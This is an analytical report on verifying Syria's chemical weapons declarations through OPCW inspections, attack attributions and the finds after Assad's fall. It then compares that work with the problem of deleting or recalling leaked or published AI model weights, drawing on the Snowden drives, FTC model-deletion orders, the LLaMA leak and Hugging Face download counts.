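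An amendment did not necessarily close an issue. In 2016 the Secretariat could not verify the explanations Syria gave with its latest amendments, and some contradicted its earlier statements. The number of open issues is a poor measure of how much was missing, since one issue might concern a few laboratory rooms and another many tonnes of agent. According to the OPCW, the 19 issues still open when Assad fell involved "large quantities" of potentially undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

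In its standard wording, the Secretariat said that the declaration "still cannot be considered accurate and complete", which is not an accusation that Syria had a hidden stockpile. Üzümcü said in 2017 that there were gaps and discrepancies, but that he could not say whether a secret programme had continued after Syria joined the Convention.

### Sarin at Khan Shaykhun

Attacks after 2014 provided a different kind of evidence. On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town in north-western Syria. According to The Century Foundation, an American research institute, the United States blamed the Syrian air force and within days fired cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base, from which it said the aircraft had taken off.

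The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, set up in 2014, investigated whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to identify the attackers. Its staff could not safely visit the town where the attack happened, so they relied on witnesses and on samples collected by others. The Syrian government and its opponents gave irreconcilable accounts of the attack, but environmental samples from both sides tested positive for sarin. Even Russia accepted that somebody had used sarin, according to Salon Syria's *Mission Impossible*.

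The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN Security Council had created in 2015, was responsible for identifying the attackers. Its investigators compared the sarin from Khan Shaykhun with DF, the sarin precursor, from Syria's declared stock. DF contains traces of by-products that depend on how a factory makes it, and some of them end up in the sarin. The investigators found the same chemical markers in the Syrian DF and in the samples from the town. One was hexafluorophosphate, which indicated that the DF was made with hydrogen fluoride. Others came from an impurity in the raw materials.

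In October 2017, investigators concluded that the sarin had "most likely" been made with DF from Syria's original stock, and they held the Syrian government responsible, according to al-bab.

The Cape Ray's crew had destroyed all 581.5 tonnes of the declared DF by August 2014. Syria could have kept some DF back, or made more later by the same process, and either would have breached the Convention. Or someone could have stolen some before the convoys left. The chemical match alone can't rule out theft, so the investigators also relied on evidence that an aircraft had dropped the bomb, since the rebels had no air force.

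An undeclared stock only a thousandth the size of Syria's declared DF would have weighed over half a tonne and could have supplied several attacks.

Khan Shaykhun was one of four suspected nerve agent attacks between December 2016 and April 2017 that Human Rights Watch documented. All four took place where rebel offensives threatened government air bases, which gave the government a military motive.

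### Chlorine attacks

Most of the recorded attacks involved chlorine, which cities use to treat drinking water. Two inspectors told Reuters that by 2017 helicopters had dropped as many as 100 barrel bombs containing chlorine cylinders. An army can get chlorine without a secret stock, as with chloropicrin in Ukraine, so a chlorine attack is weak evidence about whether Syria's 2013 declaration was complete. Sarin, by contrast, has no civilian use and takes a specialised plant to make.

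Chlorine use is also harder to prove. The gas evaporates and reacts so quickly that detecting it requires the right equipment at the site during the attack, according to al-bab's *Chlorine as a weapon in the Syrian conflict* (2018). Investigators therefore have to rely more on witnesses, damaged cylinders and the compounds that chlorine forms with other materials.

The table lists some of the main findings on who was responsible. The Joint Investigative Mechanism ended its work in November 2017 after seven reports, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*. Russia had vetoed the mechanism's renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the Secretariat identify perpetrators itself, and its Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later.

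| Attack | Chemical | Held responsible | Investigating body | Evidence of an undeclared stock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | chlorine | Syrian government | Joint Investigative Mechanism | weak |
| Marea, August 2015 | sulfur mustard | Islamic State | Joint Investigative Mechanism | none against the government |
| Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | sarin | Syrian air force | Investigation and Identification Team | strong |
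| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | sarin | Syrian government | Joint Investigative Mechanism | strong |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | chlorine | Syrian air force | Investigation and Identification Team | weak |
| Douma, April 2018 | chlorine | Syrian air force | Investigation and Identification Team | weak |

The OPCW team's mandate is to establish the facts. Its usual standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. The team cannot convict anyone or formally find that a state has broken the Convention, as the OPCW (2026) noted in the team's fifth report.

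### The Syrian and Russian objections

Syria denied every attack attributed to it and blamed its opponents. Atieh complained that the Fact-Finding Mission relied on open sources, hostile intelligence services and false witnesses supplied by terrorists. He also said it confirmed allegations by Syria's opponents but never the government's. In June 2024, for example, the mission had found insufficient evidence of chemical weapons use in two incidents in Hama governorate in 2017. Russia also argued that the OPCW had no legal authority to assign blame.

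The objection about sources has some force where investigators could not reach the site and relied on people with an interest in the outcome. It is weaker for Khan Shaykhun, where the Syrian government's own samples contained sarin. A consistent bias against Syria would also not explain why investigators blamed Islamic State for the mustard attack on Marea.

American missiles struck Shayrat before the OPCW had reported on Khan Shaykhun, and the coalition's strikes of April 2018 came before the OPCW's report on Douma. The second report on each chemical attack also had a different purpose from the first, to establish who was responsible. These facts count against the British columnist Peter Hitchens's suggestion that whenever an official report failed to justify a Western attack on Syria, a new one appeared that did.

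The most disputed attack killed 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The Fact-Finding Mission concluded the next year that the chemical was probably chlorine. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders onto apartment buildings. Syria and Russia maintained that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group, staged the scene.

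Two former OPCW inspectors gave this argument more weight by challenging the 2019 report. In an engineering assessment that was later leaked, one of them argued that the cylinders had more probably been placed by hand. An OPCW inquiry answered in 2020 that both men had played limited roles and had left before the mission did much of its analysis, but it did not address the engineering. The 2023 report did, using outside experts to model the impacts, and it rejected the theory that the scene had been staged.

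OPCW staff inspected the cylinders in storage in November 2020. In July 2021, Syria reported that an attack on a former production plant had destroyed them, so nobody can examine them again. The plant was 60 kilometres from the store, and the Secretariat asked who had moved the cylinders there. Three years later it had received no answer, according to *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2024).

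### The 2020 decision and the 2021 suspension

For years the OPCW's members could not agree on how to respond to the gaps in Syria's declaration. In July 2016 the United States proposed a decision on them, but the Executive Council did not reach consensus, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 August 2016 from the Secretary-General* (2016).

The Council acted in July 2020, after the Investigation and Identification Team had blamed the Syrian air force for the three attacks on Ltamenah. It gave Syria 90 days to do the following:

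- declare where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used in those attacks
- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin, sarin precursors and any chlorine meant for use as a weapon
- resolve every outstanding issue with its first declaration

The Director-General had to report on the outcome within 100 days, according to HSToday, an American security news site. Syria did none of the three.

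The Conference then used Article XII, which the members had considered unsuitable for Russia and the United States when those two missed their deadlines. On 21 April 2021 it suspended several of Syria's rights, including its rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, until Syria met the demands. The OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights. The vote was 87 to 15, according to al-bab's *Denying the obvious*, which describes the penalty as relatively mild. The other 91 members abstained or were absent.

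Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) describes how Syria responded by cooperating less. Syria repeatedly refused a visa to the assessment team's lead technical expert, and when the Secretariat suggested a smaller meeting in Beirut, Syria insisted on excluding the same person. The two sides exchanged letters instead, although the Secretariat had found between 2016 and 2019 that letters achieved less than visits. Formal consultations resumed only in October 2023, after a gap of more than two and a half years. Three issues were then resolved, but the samples from 2020 and 2023 soon added two more.

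Complying could have harmed Assad's government far more than losing a vote in The Hague did. To meet the first demand, it would have had to identify the sites involved in attacks it denied carrying out, which would have given prosecutors evidence against its own officers. Russia could still veto any Security Council sanctions.

In 2013 Assad faced a credible threat of air strikes and could avert them by giving up his stockpile. The governments that struck Syria in 2017 and 2018 were responding to chemical attacks, and they did not offer to hold back in exchange for a complete declaration. When Assad fell in December 2024, Syria had still not met any of the Council's three demands.

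## What was found in Syria after Assad, 2024 to 2026

Rebels drove Bashar al-Assad from power in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW's inspectors back. In May 2026 they found undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, something they had failed to do in ten years of dealing with Assad's officials. They also learned that even a cooperative government may know little about weapons its predecessor hid.

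### The Israeli air strikes

Israel began bombing Syrian military sites within days of Assad's fall. Its foreign minister, Gideon Saar, said the targets included "residual chemical weapons capabilities", which Israel did not want radicals to capture (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Inspectors had verified in 2016 that everything Syria had declared was gone, so Israel must have believed that Syria still had undeclared weapons or equipment. Israel could not have asked for a challenge inspection because it has never ratified the Convention.

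Nobody appears to have published a count of what the strikes destroyed. As with the weapons that Iraq secretly destroyed in 1991, inspectors may find fragments or traces of agent, but they will struggle to work out how much there was. The strikes may well have kept others from getting some of the weapons, but they also made it harder to draw up a complete material balance. Türkiye's representative told the Security Council that the strikes could also have destroyed evidence of past attacks, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the transcript of a September meeting.

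### More than 100 suspected sites

On 8 February 2025 the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, met Syria's interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus. Arias called the visit "a reset" after eleven years of obstruction, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). His delegation included a member of the Investigation and Identification Team, the first to work in Syria.

The new authorities accepted that the Convention still bound Syria. But they told the OPCW they did not know which parts of the chemical weapons programme Assad's government had left undeclared, the OPCW reported in October 2025. The people who did know had good reason to keep quiet because they could face prosecution.

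Syria had declared 26 locations. The Secretariat had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme, including military bases, airfields and research centres. Many were probably damaged and dangerous to enter.

Teams began visiting sites in March 2025 and had been to more than 20 by May 2026. At that pace, the rest would take roughly another five years. The Secretariat wanted a permanent base in Damascus, but the Syrian authorities could offer only the shells of buildings or private villas that needed expensive security work. In October 2025, the Secretariat settled for more space in a compound that already met UN security standards.

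### Barrels, boxes and missing cylinders

Samples taken from an undeclared location in April 2025 contained signs of nerve agents. That August, inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Four more samples, taken from the barrels in January 2026, contained a second agent. In its report of 24 May 2026, the OPCW named neither agent and did not estimate how much the barrels had held. The barrels could have been a hidden store or a waste dump.

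The documents may eventually be more useful than the samples, because a production log can show how much agent a plant made. Inspectors copied more than 6,000 documents at the sites they visited in 2025. The new authorities gave them 34 sealed boxes of papers in January 2026 and three more, containing over 7,500 pages, in March. Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, put the total at more than 60,000 pages, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

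Inspectors also interviewed former experts from the programme. In March 2026 the OPCW reported that these interviews further supported its conclusion that Assad's government had not declared everything. By then its Secretariat had begun a full reassessment, which includes an inventory of every site, munition and piece of equipment connected with the programme.

Despite the authorities' cooperation, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area that the Secretariat already knew about. Inspectors visited the area in late January 2026, and the Syrian army opened an investigation into the disappearance. Syria later sent the OPCW preliminary findings, but in May the Secretariat was still waiting for the rest.

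In September China's representative told the Security Council that Syria should learn from the "unauthorized destruction" of steel cylinders suspected of being chemical weapons. He urged the government to keep unrelated officials away from such finds. He probably meant the same cylinders, although he gave no number or location. If so, someone on the government's side may have destroyed them before inspectors could identify their contents.

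War then interrupted the search. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February, and by 10 March the OPCW had paused further site visits, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Its staff left Syria a week later, after UN security managers warned of credible threats against several places in the country. They continued to work on the documents in The Hague.

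### The finds of May 2026

A team returned at the beginning of May and went to several undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central parts of Syria. It had not finished when the OPCW announced the first results on 26 May. The same day, Mohamad Katoub, Syria's envoy to the OPCW, gave Reuters a more detailed account, which appears in The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. The two accounts are compatible, but some of the details come only from Katoub:

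| | OPCW's report | Katoub's account |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions | "dozens", including aerial bombs and rockets | more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs |
| Chemicals | some, stored separately and still under analysis | ingredients for sarin, and hexamine |
| Equipment | some, still under analysis | equipment for mixing and storing agents |
| Documents | thousands of pages | not mentioned |

Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, writes that the OPCW's teams recovered more than 70 munitions. The OPCW's report gives no exact number, and neither it nor Katoub gave separate counts of bombs and rockets.

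Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said on 4 June that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013 (United Nations, 2026). The American delegation later named them as M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets and said they were empty.

Assad's forces used hexamine to stabilise sarin, according to Katoub. Hexamine is also an ordinary industrial chemical, sold as solid fuel for camping stoves, so finding it alone would prove little. Finding it during the same searches as chemical bombs and mixing equipment is much more incriminating.

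Katoub also said that the authorities had arrested 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme. Several had been major generals under Assad, and at least four were on European, British or American sanctions lists. He did not name them because the investigation was still under way.

### Who owned the bombs, and when

Russia objected that the OPCW was assigning blame before investigating properly, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In September, Russia's representative added that armed groups had controlled much of Syria during the war and that Islamic State had the skills to make chemical weapons.

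The M4000 bombs are far more likely to have belonged to Assad's government than to the rebels, who had no aircraft from which to drop them. Assad's forces also held most of the coast throughout the war. Islamic State did use sulfur mustard at Marea, however, so it is reasonable to ask who had held each site. The documents and the suspects may provide the answers.

If investigators can show that the Syrian government's forces stored the same type of rocket that hit Ghouta, the government's old claim that the rebels fired those rockets becomes harder to believe. A matching type does not prove who fired them, which the UN team in 2013 had no mandate to decide.

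The OPCW has also not said publicly how old the munitions are, so Syria may have left them out of its first declaration or made them afterwards. Either way, Assad's government hid them, since a clerical error is unlikely to explain dozens of chemical munitions at several sites.

### The June declarations and the return of Syria's vote

In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration again. It added a 28th production plant, a newly discovered chemical used to make nerve agents, the empty munitions, and two storage sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs. Syria was keeping the new finds at these two sites, so the sites are not evidence of further hidden depots.

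On 9 July the Executive Council restored the rights that Syria had lost in 2021, including its vote. When the members suspended those rights, they said Syria would regain them once it met the Council's three demands of July 2020. According to the OPCW, Syria had met none of them by late May. But in November 2025 the Conference had authorised the Council to restore the rights after considering "any progress made", so the Council could act before Syria met the original conditions.

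The decision passed by consensus, with both the United States and Russia in favour. Members gave up some leverage by restoring Syria's vote, although suspending it had not made Assad's government cooperate. The new government had opened the sites itself, and keeping the suspension until it explained every discrepancy might have punished it for years for records it didn't have.

China joined the consensus but still objects to the OPCW teams that identify who carried out attacks. It wants them disbanded once the work in Syria is complete. Syria, by contrast, says it is preparing the first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons there.

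### Forty-two empty bombs

In July the Council also approved inspection arrangements for the two storage sites and a plan for verifying the destruction of unfilled munitions at Al-Qutayfah. In August inspectors confirmed that the stocks they checked matched Syria's new declarations and then verified the irreversible destruction of 42 aerial bombs. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014.

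The bombs were destroyed about three months after their discovery, far less than the Convention's usual preparation time for a new plant. They were empty, so workers could destroy them mechanically without neutralising any agent. Olabi told the Security Council that Syria had begun destroying "chemical materials", but the 42 items inspectors had verified were bomb casings. The newly declared chemical still had to be dealt with.

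If Katoub's figure of more than 70 was right, about 30 of the munitions found in May remained, presumably including the rockets. Syria destroyed the first of these in November, judging by reports from its state news agency, SANA. Shatta (2026), in *Al-Saleh accueille favorablement la destruction du 1er missile chimique du régime déchu*, reported on 23 November that Raed al-Saleh, the minister for emergencies, had welcomed the destruction of the first chemical "missile". Three days later Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, reported that the Secretariat had verified the destruction. Arabic has one word for rockets and missiles, so the "missile" was probably a Volcano rocket.

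Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as Director-General, spoke to the Convention's members on 24 November. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that she cited the 42 bombs and "important progress" in Syria. For now, Syria's account is the only evidence that the rocket was destroyed.

### Destroying weapons where they lie

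Syria destroyed the 42 bombs through a version of the Convention's usual procedure, at a designated plant and under a plan the Council had approved. This procedure works only if somebody can move the weapons to the plant safely. Barrels that have rusted through underground may leak when workers lift them, and a site that soldiers cannot guard for long may attract thieves.

On 8 October 2025 the Council adopted decision EC-110/DEC.1, which allows Syria to destroy such remnants where they are found in exceptional cases. The Secretariat and Syria must first work out a plan for destroying the remnants and verifying the result. The method must protect workers and the environment and preserve evidence of past chemical attacks.

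The last requirement conflicts with the others, because destroying a weapon also destroys evidence that investigators could use. A buried barrel might contain by-products like those that linked the Khan Shaykhun sarin to Syria's declared precursor, and a bomb casing might carry a serial number that also appears in an air force logbook. Inspectors would therefore want to take samples, photographs and measurements before destruction begins, and to record who handles each sample. The Secretariat can pass this evidence to a UN body that builds cases for prosecutors.

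Russia called the decision a dangerous precedent. A government with something to hide could misuse a general right to destroy weapons quickly on the spot, by claiming an emergency and destroying the evidence before inspectors could examine it. This decision limits that danger because it applies only to Syria and still requires verification. How well it protects evidence will depend on the detailed arrangements, which the two sides were still discussing in May 2026.

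The same decision ended the Secretariat's duty to inspect two Syrian research sites, Barzah and Jamrayah, twice a year. Inspectors may still go there when they think it useful.

### Old suspicions and new evidence

The finds bear out the Secretariat's main conclusion, that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They answer fewer of its detailed questions:

| Earlier suspicion | Evidence since Assad's fall | What remains open |
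|---|---|---|
| Syria had kept chemical bombs | dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets | the fate of at least 2,000 bombs it said it had converted |
| Syria had made agents at undeclared places | one more plant declared, nerve agent traces at an undeclared location | what most of the 100 or more suspected sites were for |
| Syria had made more agent than it declared | two agents in buried barrels, a new precursor | 15 tonnes of nerve agent and 70 tonnes of mustard said to have gone on research |
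| The government still had sarin in 2017 | bombs of the type used that year, and sarin ingredients, according to Katoub | where and when it made the sarin |

The 42 destroyed bombs equal about 2 per cent of the 2,000 that Assad's government said it had converted, and they may not come from that group. Finding intact bombs makes the government's claim less believable, but it does not show that the rest still exist. The air force could have dropped many of them in the war, with or without chemicals inside.

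The new precursor could help answer the question about sarin if laboratories can compare its impurities with those in samples from the attacks. The OPCW has not publicly identified the chemical, so outsiders can't tell whether the comparison would work.

Of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised about the declaration, 19 were still open in September 2026, the same number as when Assad fell. A newly found bomb does not close an issue by itself and may raise as many questions as it answers, so Global Issues was premature when it wrote in June that the discovery closed a long-standing gap in Syria's account. France's representative told the Security Council that the find was "only just beginning to reveal the extent" of the hidden programme.

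### Declared stocks again

The finds are consistent with the OPCW's announcement in July 2023 that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed. But the bombs and rockets found in 2026 may already have been in Syria's stores at the time.

Since June 2026 there have again been declared chemical weapons awaiting destruction. The 2023 statement is therefore no longer true, although the inspectors correctly recorded what they saw destroyed. It will be true again once Syria has destroyed the new items, until the next amendment. The empty bombs add nothing to the world total of 72,304 tonnes, which counts only chemicals. The new precursor should add to it, but the OPCW has not published its weight.

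In May 2026 Katoub told *Arms Control Today*, the magazine that published Flatoff's article, that he did not believe Syria would manage a "100-percent accurate declaration", even after the amendments. He said Israeli air strikes and the fighting in the region had complicated the search. His government has good reason to want a complete list, but it would have to account for weapons that Israel may have bombed and agent that Assad's officers said they had used up decades ago. There may be no records left for some of these.

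## Attempts to delete or recall digital files and AI models, 2013 to 2026

Since 2013 a government, a regulator and several companies have tried to destroy or withdraw digital material, but none of them established that every copy was gone. A witness can confirm that a chemical shell has been destroyed by watching a machine crush it, but watching an editor cut up a hard drive confirms only that one copy of its contents is gone.

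### The Guardian's hard drives

In 2013 the British government insisted that the Guardian, a British newspaper, surrender or destroy its copy of files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The paper was using the files to report on secret American and British surveillance. On 20 July, in the basement of the paper's London offices, a senior editor and a computer expert broke up the hard drives and memory chips with angle grinders and other tools. Technicians from GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, watched, took notes and photographs, and left empty-handed, according to The Irish Times' *Guardian reveals how it destroyed NSA, GCHQ files*.

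The destruction took over three hours. The Intercept (2015) reported that GCHQ told the editors to destroy much more than the drives, including parts of keyboards, trackpad controllers, power controllers and processors. GCHQ may have included these parts because some of them contain small amounts of memory.

The technicians could confirm that the hardware was beyond use, but they apparently had to rely on the Guardian's account of what it had held. GCHQ had wanted to inspect the material first, destroy it itself and take away the remains, but the Guardian refused, according to an account on Zeus News. Officials had hoped to learn how Snowden had leaked the files and which reporters had read them.

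Alan Rusbridger, the paper's editor, had already told officials that copies existed abroad. Copies remained intact in Brazil and the United States, according to DW's *Muzzling the press*, and Rusbridger called the destruction a "peculiarly pointless piece of symbolism". The paper destroyed its computers partly so that it could keep reporting from another country.

The NSA knew about the plan beforehand. On 19 July one of its senior officials, Richard Ledgett, wrote "Good news, at least on this front" in an email headed "Guardian data being destroyed", as WGBH (2014) reported. The benefit to the two governments was fairly modest, because thieves had one fewer place to steal the files from but the Guardian could still publish them.

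### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can make a company delete an AI model built with wrongly obtained data. Its best-known such case was against Everalbum, the Californian maker of the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum had switched on face recognition for most users without asking them. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them, the FTC said.

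Everalbum had also combined users' photos with millions of public ones to develop face recognition services, which it sold to other businesses. Millar and Marshall write on a consumer law blog that the 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had closed their accounts, the data it had derived from images of users who had not consented to face recognition, and any models or algorithms it had developed from users' images without their explicit consent. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC, called the last requirement a "significant precedent" for AI, according to Sorenson.

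Everalbum had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The FTC could also demand documents and interview employees, but the order did not require an outside inspector to check the company's computers.

The FTC used the same remedy in later cases. In March 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled charges that their weight-loss app had collected children's data without parental consent. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms built with it. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, agreed to delete the images and any models derived from them. It also had to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them, and to ask those companies for written confirmation.

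A sworn statement is better evidence than an ordinary promise, because executives who lie risk prosecution and an employee may report them. But executives can honestly swear that they deleted every copy and still be wrong if an engineer left one on an old backup drive. These were relatively easy cases, because each company had a limited number of people with access to its models and no obvious reason to give the files away.

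### The leak of LLaMA

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. On 24 February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, chose a release between the two, offering the weights of its new language model, LLaMA, only to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use the model commercially. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, somebody posted a link to the whole package a week later on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The package contained four models, the largest with 65 billion weights.

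The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another. It needs no central website that a company could ask to remove the file. Several such links soon circulated, and somebody asked for one to be added to Facebook's research page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to CyberScoop.

Users also put the model on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Meta sent takedown requests alleging copyright infringement. GitHub (2023) applied Meta's notice of 20 March to 403 repositories, or project folders, made up of one original and 402 copies by other users. GitHub included the copies because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed to the same extent as the original. The figure of 403 is therefore not a count of the copies of LLaMA that existed.

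Takedown requests can make a leaked model harder to find, and someone looking for LLaMA may well have given up when a link stopped working. The requests did not remove copies already on people's computers. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM 2

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of the language model WizardLM 2 and removed them a few hours later. The researchers had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing the company required before release, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

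Several people had downloaded WizardLM 2 before Microsoft withdrew it, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, so it remained available. Meta had initially limited its leaked model to approved researchers, but Microsoft had let anyone download WizardLM 2, so it had even less idea who had a copy.

### Counting downloads

Millions of people now use Hugging Face, which had over 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 of the most important language models there. These are some of their totals up to 23 May 2026:

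| Model | Publisher | Weights, billions | Downloads, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | Alibaba | 2 | 206.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 8 | 152.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | about 20 | 68.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | about 120 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 | 24.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot AI | about 1,000 | 11.7 |

GLM-5.3, an AI model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had about 410,000 downloads within days of its release on 4 September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

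None of these figures is a count of copies. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site records a download whenever a computer requests a particular file, usually a small settings file called config.json and not the weights. It also counts requests for information about the file that don't fetch the file itself. The site counts repeat downloads by the same user too, according to its *Publisher Analytics*.

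The true number of copies of a model could be higher or lower than its download count. An automatic test that loads a model from the site 50 times a day would add 5,000 downloads in 100 days and leave at most one lasting copy. If a company downloads the same model once and installs it on 1,000 servers, it adds one download and 1,000 copies. Lambert and Brand point out both problems, and note that people also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

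All-time download counts can also fall, as users discussed in the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. The company presumably revised its figures, since a completed download can't be undone.

Download counts are still a reasonable guide to popularity, and Lambert and Brand found similar trends in other measures of use. But the counts don't show who has a model or where, which a publisher would need to know to recall it.

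Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under 1 billion weights account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1 per cent, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese article on the site's summer report. The most capable models are usually large, so probably far fewer copies of them exist.

Storing a copy of a model is much easier than running it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026). Running it takes many expensive chips, but it fits on an ordinary 2-terabyte hard drive, and someone could keep it there until suitable chips became cheaper.

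### Modified versions

Many users publish altered versions of the models they download. They may train a model further for a particular task, or round its weights so that it takes up less space and runs on a cheaper computer. If the original publisher withdraws its model, these versions stay online unless the site or their uploaders remove them.

Alibaba's Qwen models have the most modified versions. Hugging Face's summer report counted 151,448, with another 180 to 210 appearing each day, according to Constellation Research. At that rate there would have been about 175,000 by the end of November, which fits the autumn report's figure of over 170,000. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), but its count may have included versions on other websites.

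Some of these are modified versions of modified versions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models at least two steps removed from an original accounted for 7 per cent of downloads. Researchers can trace these versions only if each uploader names the model they started from. Lambert and Brand relied on these labels, so their figures leave out any versions without a label and any that companies keep private.

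Companies also modify models released in other countries. Most of the American open-weight models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻. If the Chinese government ordered Chinese companies to withdraw their models, the American companies would still have their modified versions.

### Public models in December 2026

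*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the most capable open-weight model on 3 December 2026. It scored 337 on an index that combines several tests, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December and scored 323, a level that closed models had reached about six months earlier.

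Other estimates of the gap are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete, and Hugging Face's autumn report puts it at two to five months. The gap is wider in scientific work. On one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, while most of the open-weight models scored under 10 per cent.

Because the gap is short, even deleting every copy of a dangerous closed model might keep its abilities out of public hands for only a few months, until somebody published the weights of an equally capable model.

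### Laws on published weights

Governments can restrict a closed model after its release. Rai reports a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Anthropic could comply because customers used the model through its service and did not have the weights.

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in the organisation's September report that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it", apparently referring to open-weight models. A ban on new releases would not have removed existing copies.

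No law or international agreement appears to require everyone who has downloaded published weights to delete them. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act comes fairly close. It allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it, but the request does not extend to people who have copies. If the Commission asked Moonshot AI to recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company could remove the weights from its own page, but anyone who had saved them since their release on 4 November could keep using them or upload them again.

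## Why deletion of copied weights cannot be verified in the same way

When a developer recalls published weights, an inspector can confirm that the developer has deleted the copy on its own servers, but not that everyone else has deleted theirs. OPCW inspectors have a similar problem with hidden shells, but several properties of a weights file make the problem far worse.

### A tonne of agent and a weights file

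The table compares a tonne of sulfur mustard, loaded into shells that hold 5 kg each, with a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes.

| | A tonne of mustard | A terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 200 shells, which inspectors can count and weigh | any number of identical copies |
| Copying | takes another tonne's worth of precursors and a plant | takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte a second |
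| Hiding | about 9 tonnes of shells, most of a lorry load | one drive in a drawer |
| Keeping | the agent can solidify or leak over decades | drives wear out, but the owner can copy the file to a new one without loss |
| Cost of holding | a guarded depot with trained staff | the price of a drive |
| Traces | residue in soil and equipment, factory and purchase records | perhaps an entry in a download log |
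| Value of what survives | roughly in proportion to its weight | the whole model, from a single copy |

Inspectors could identify a model file more easily than the contents of a chemical shell. To confirm that a shell holds the declared agent, they need either instruments that can identify the filling through the steel or a sample from the opened shell. They can check a file by computing a short checksum from it and comparing the result with the declared model's. If the checksums match, the files are almost certainly identical. But changing a single weight out of a trillion alters the checksum and leaves the model working as well as before, so a cheat could easily disguise a copy.

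Copies of model weights are much harder to count than tonnes of chemical agent. A government that made 50 tonnes of agent has 50 tonnes minus whatever it has used, lost or destroyed, and UNSCOM relied on this arithmetic when it drew up its material balance for Iraq. But a week after a developer publishes a model, there may be ten copies or a million, and the developer's purchases and electricity bills would be the same either way.

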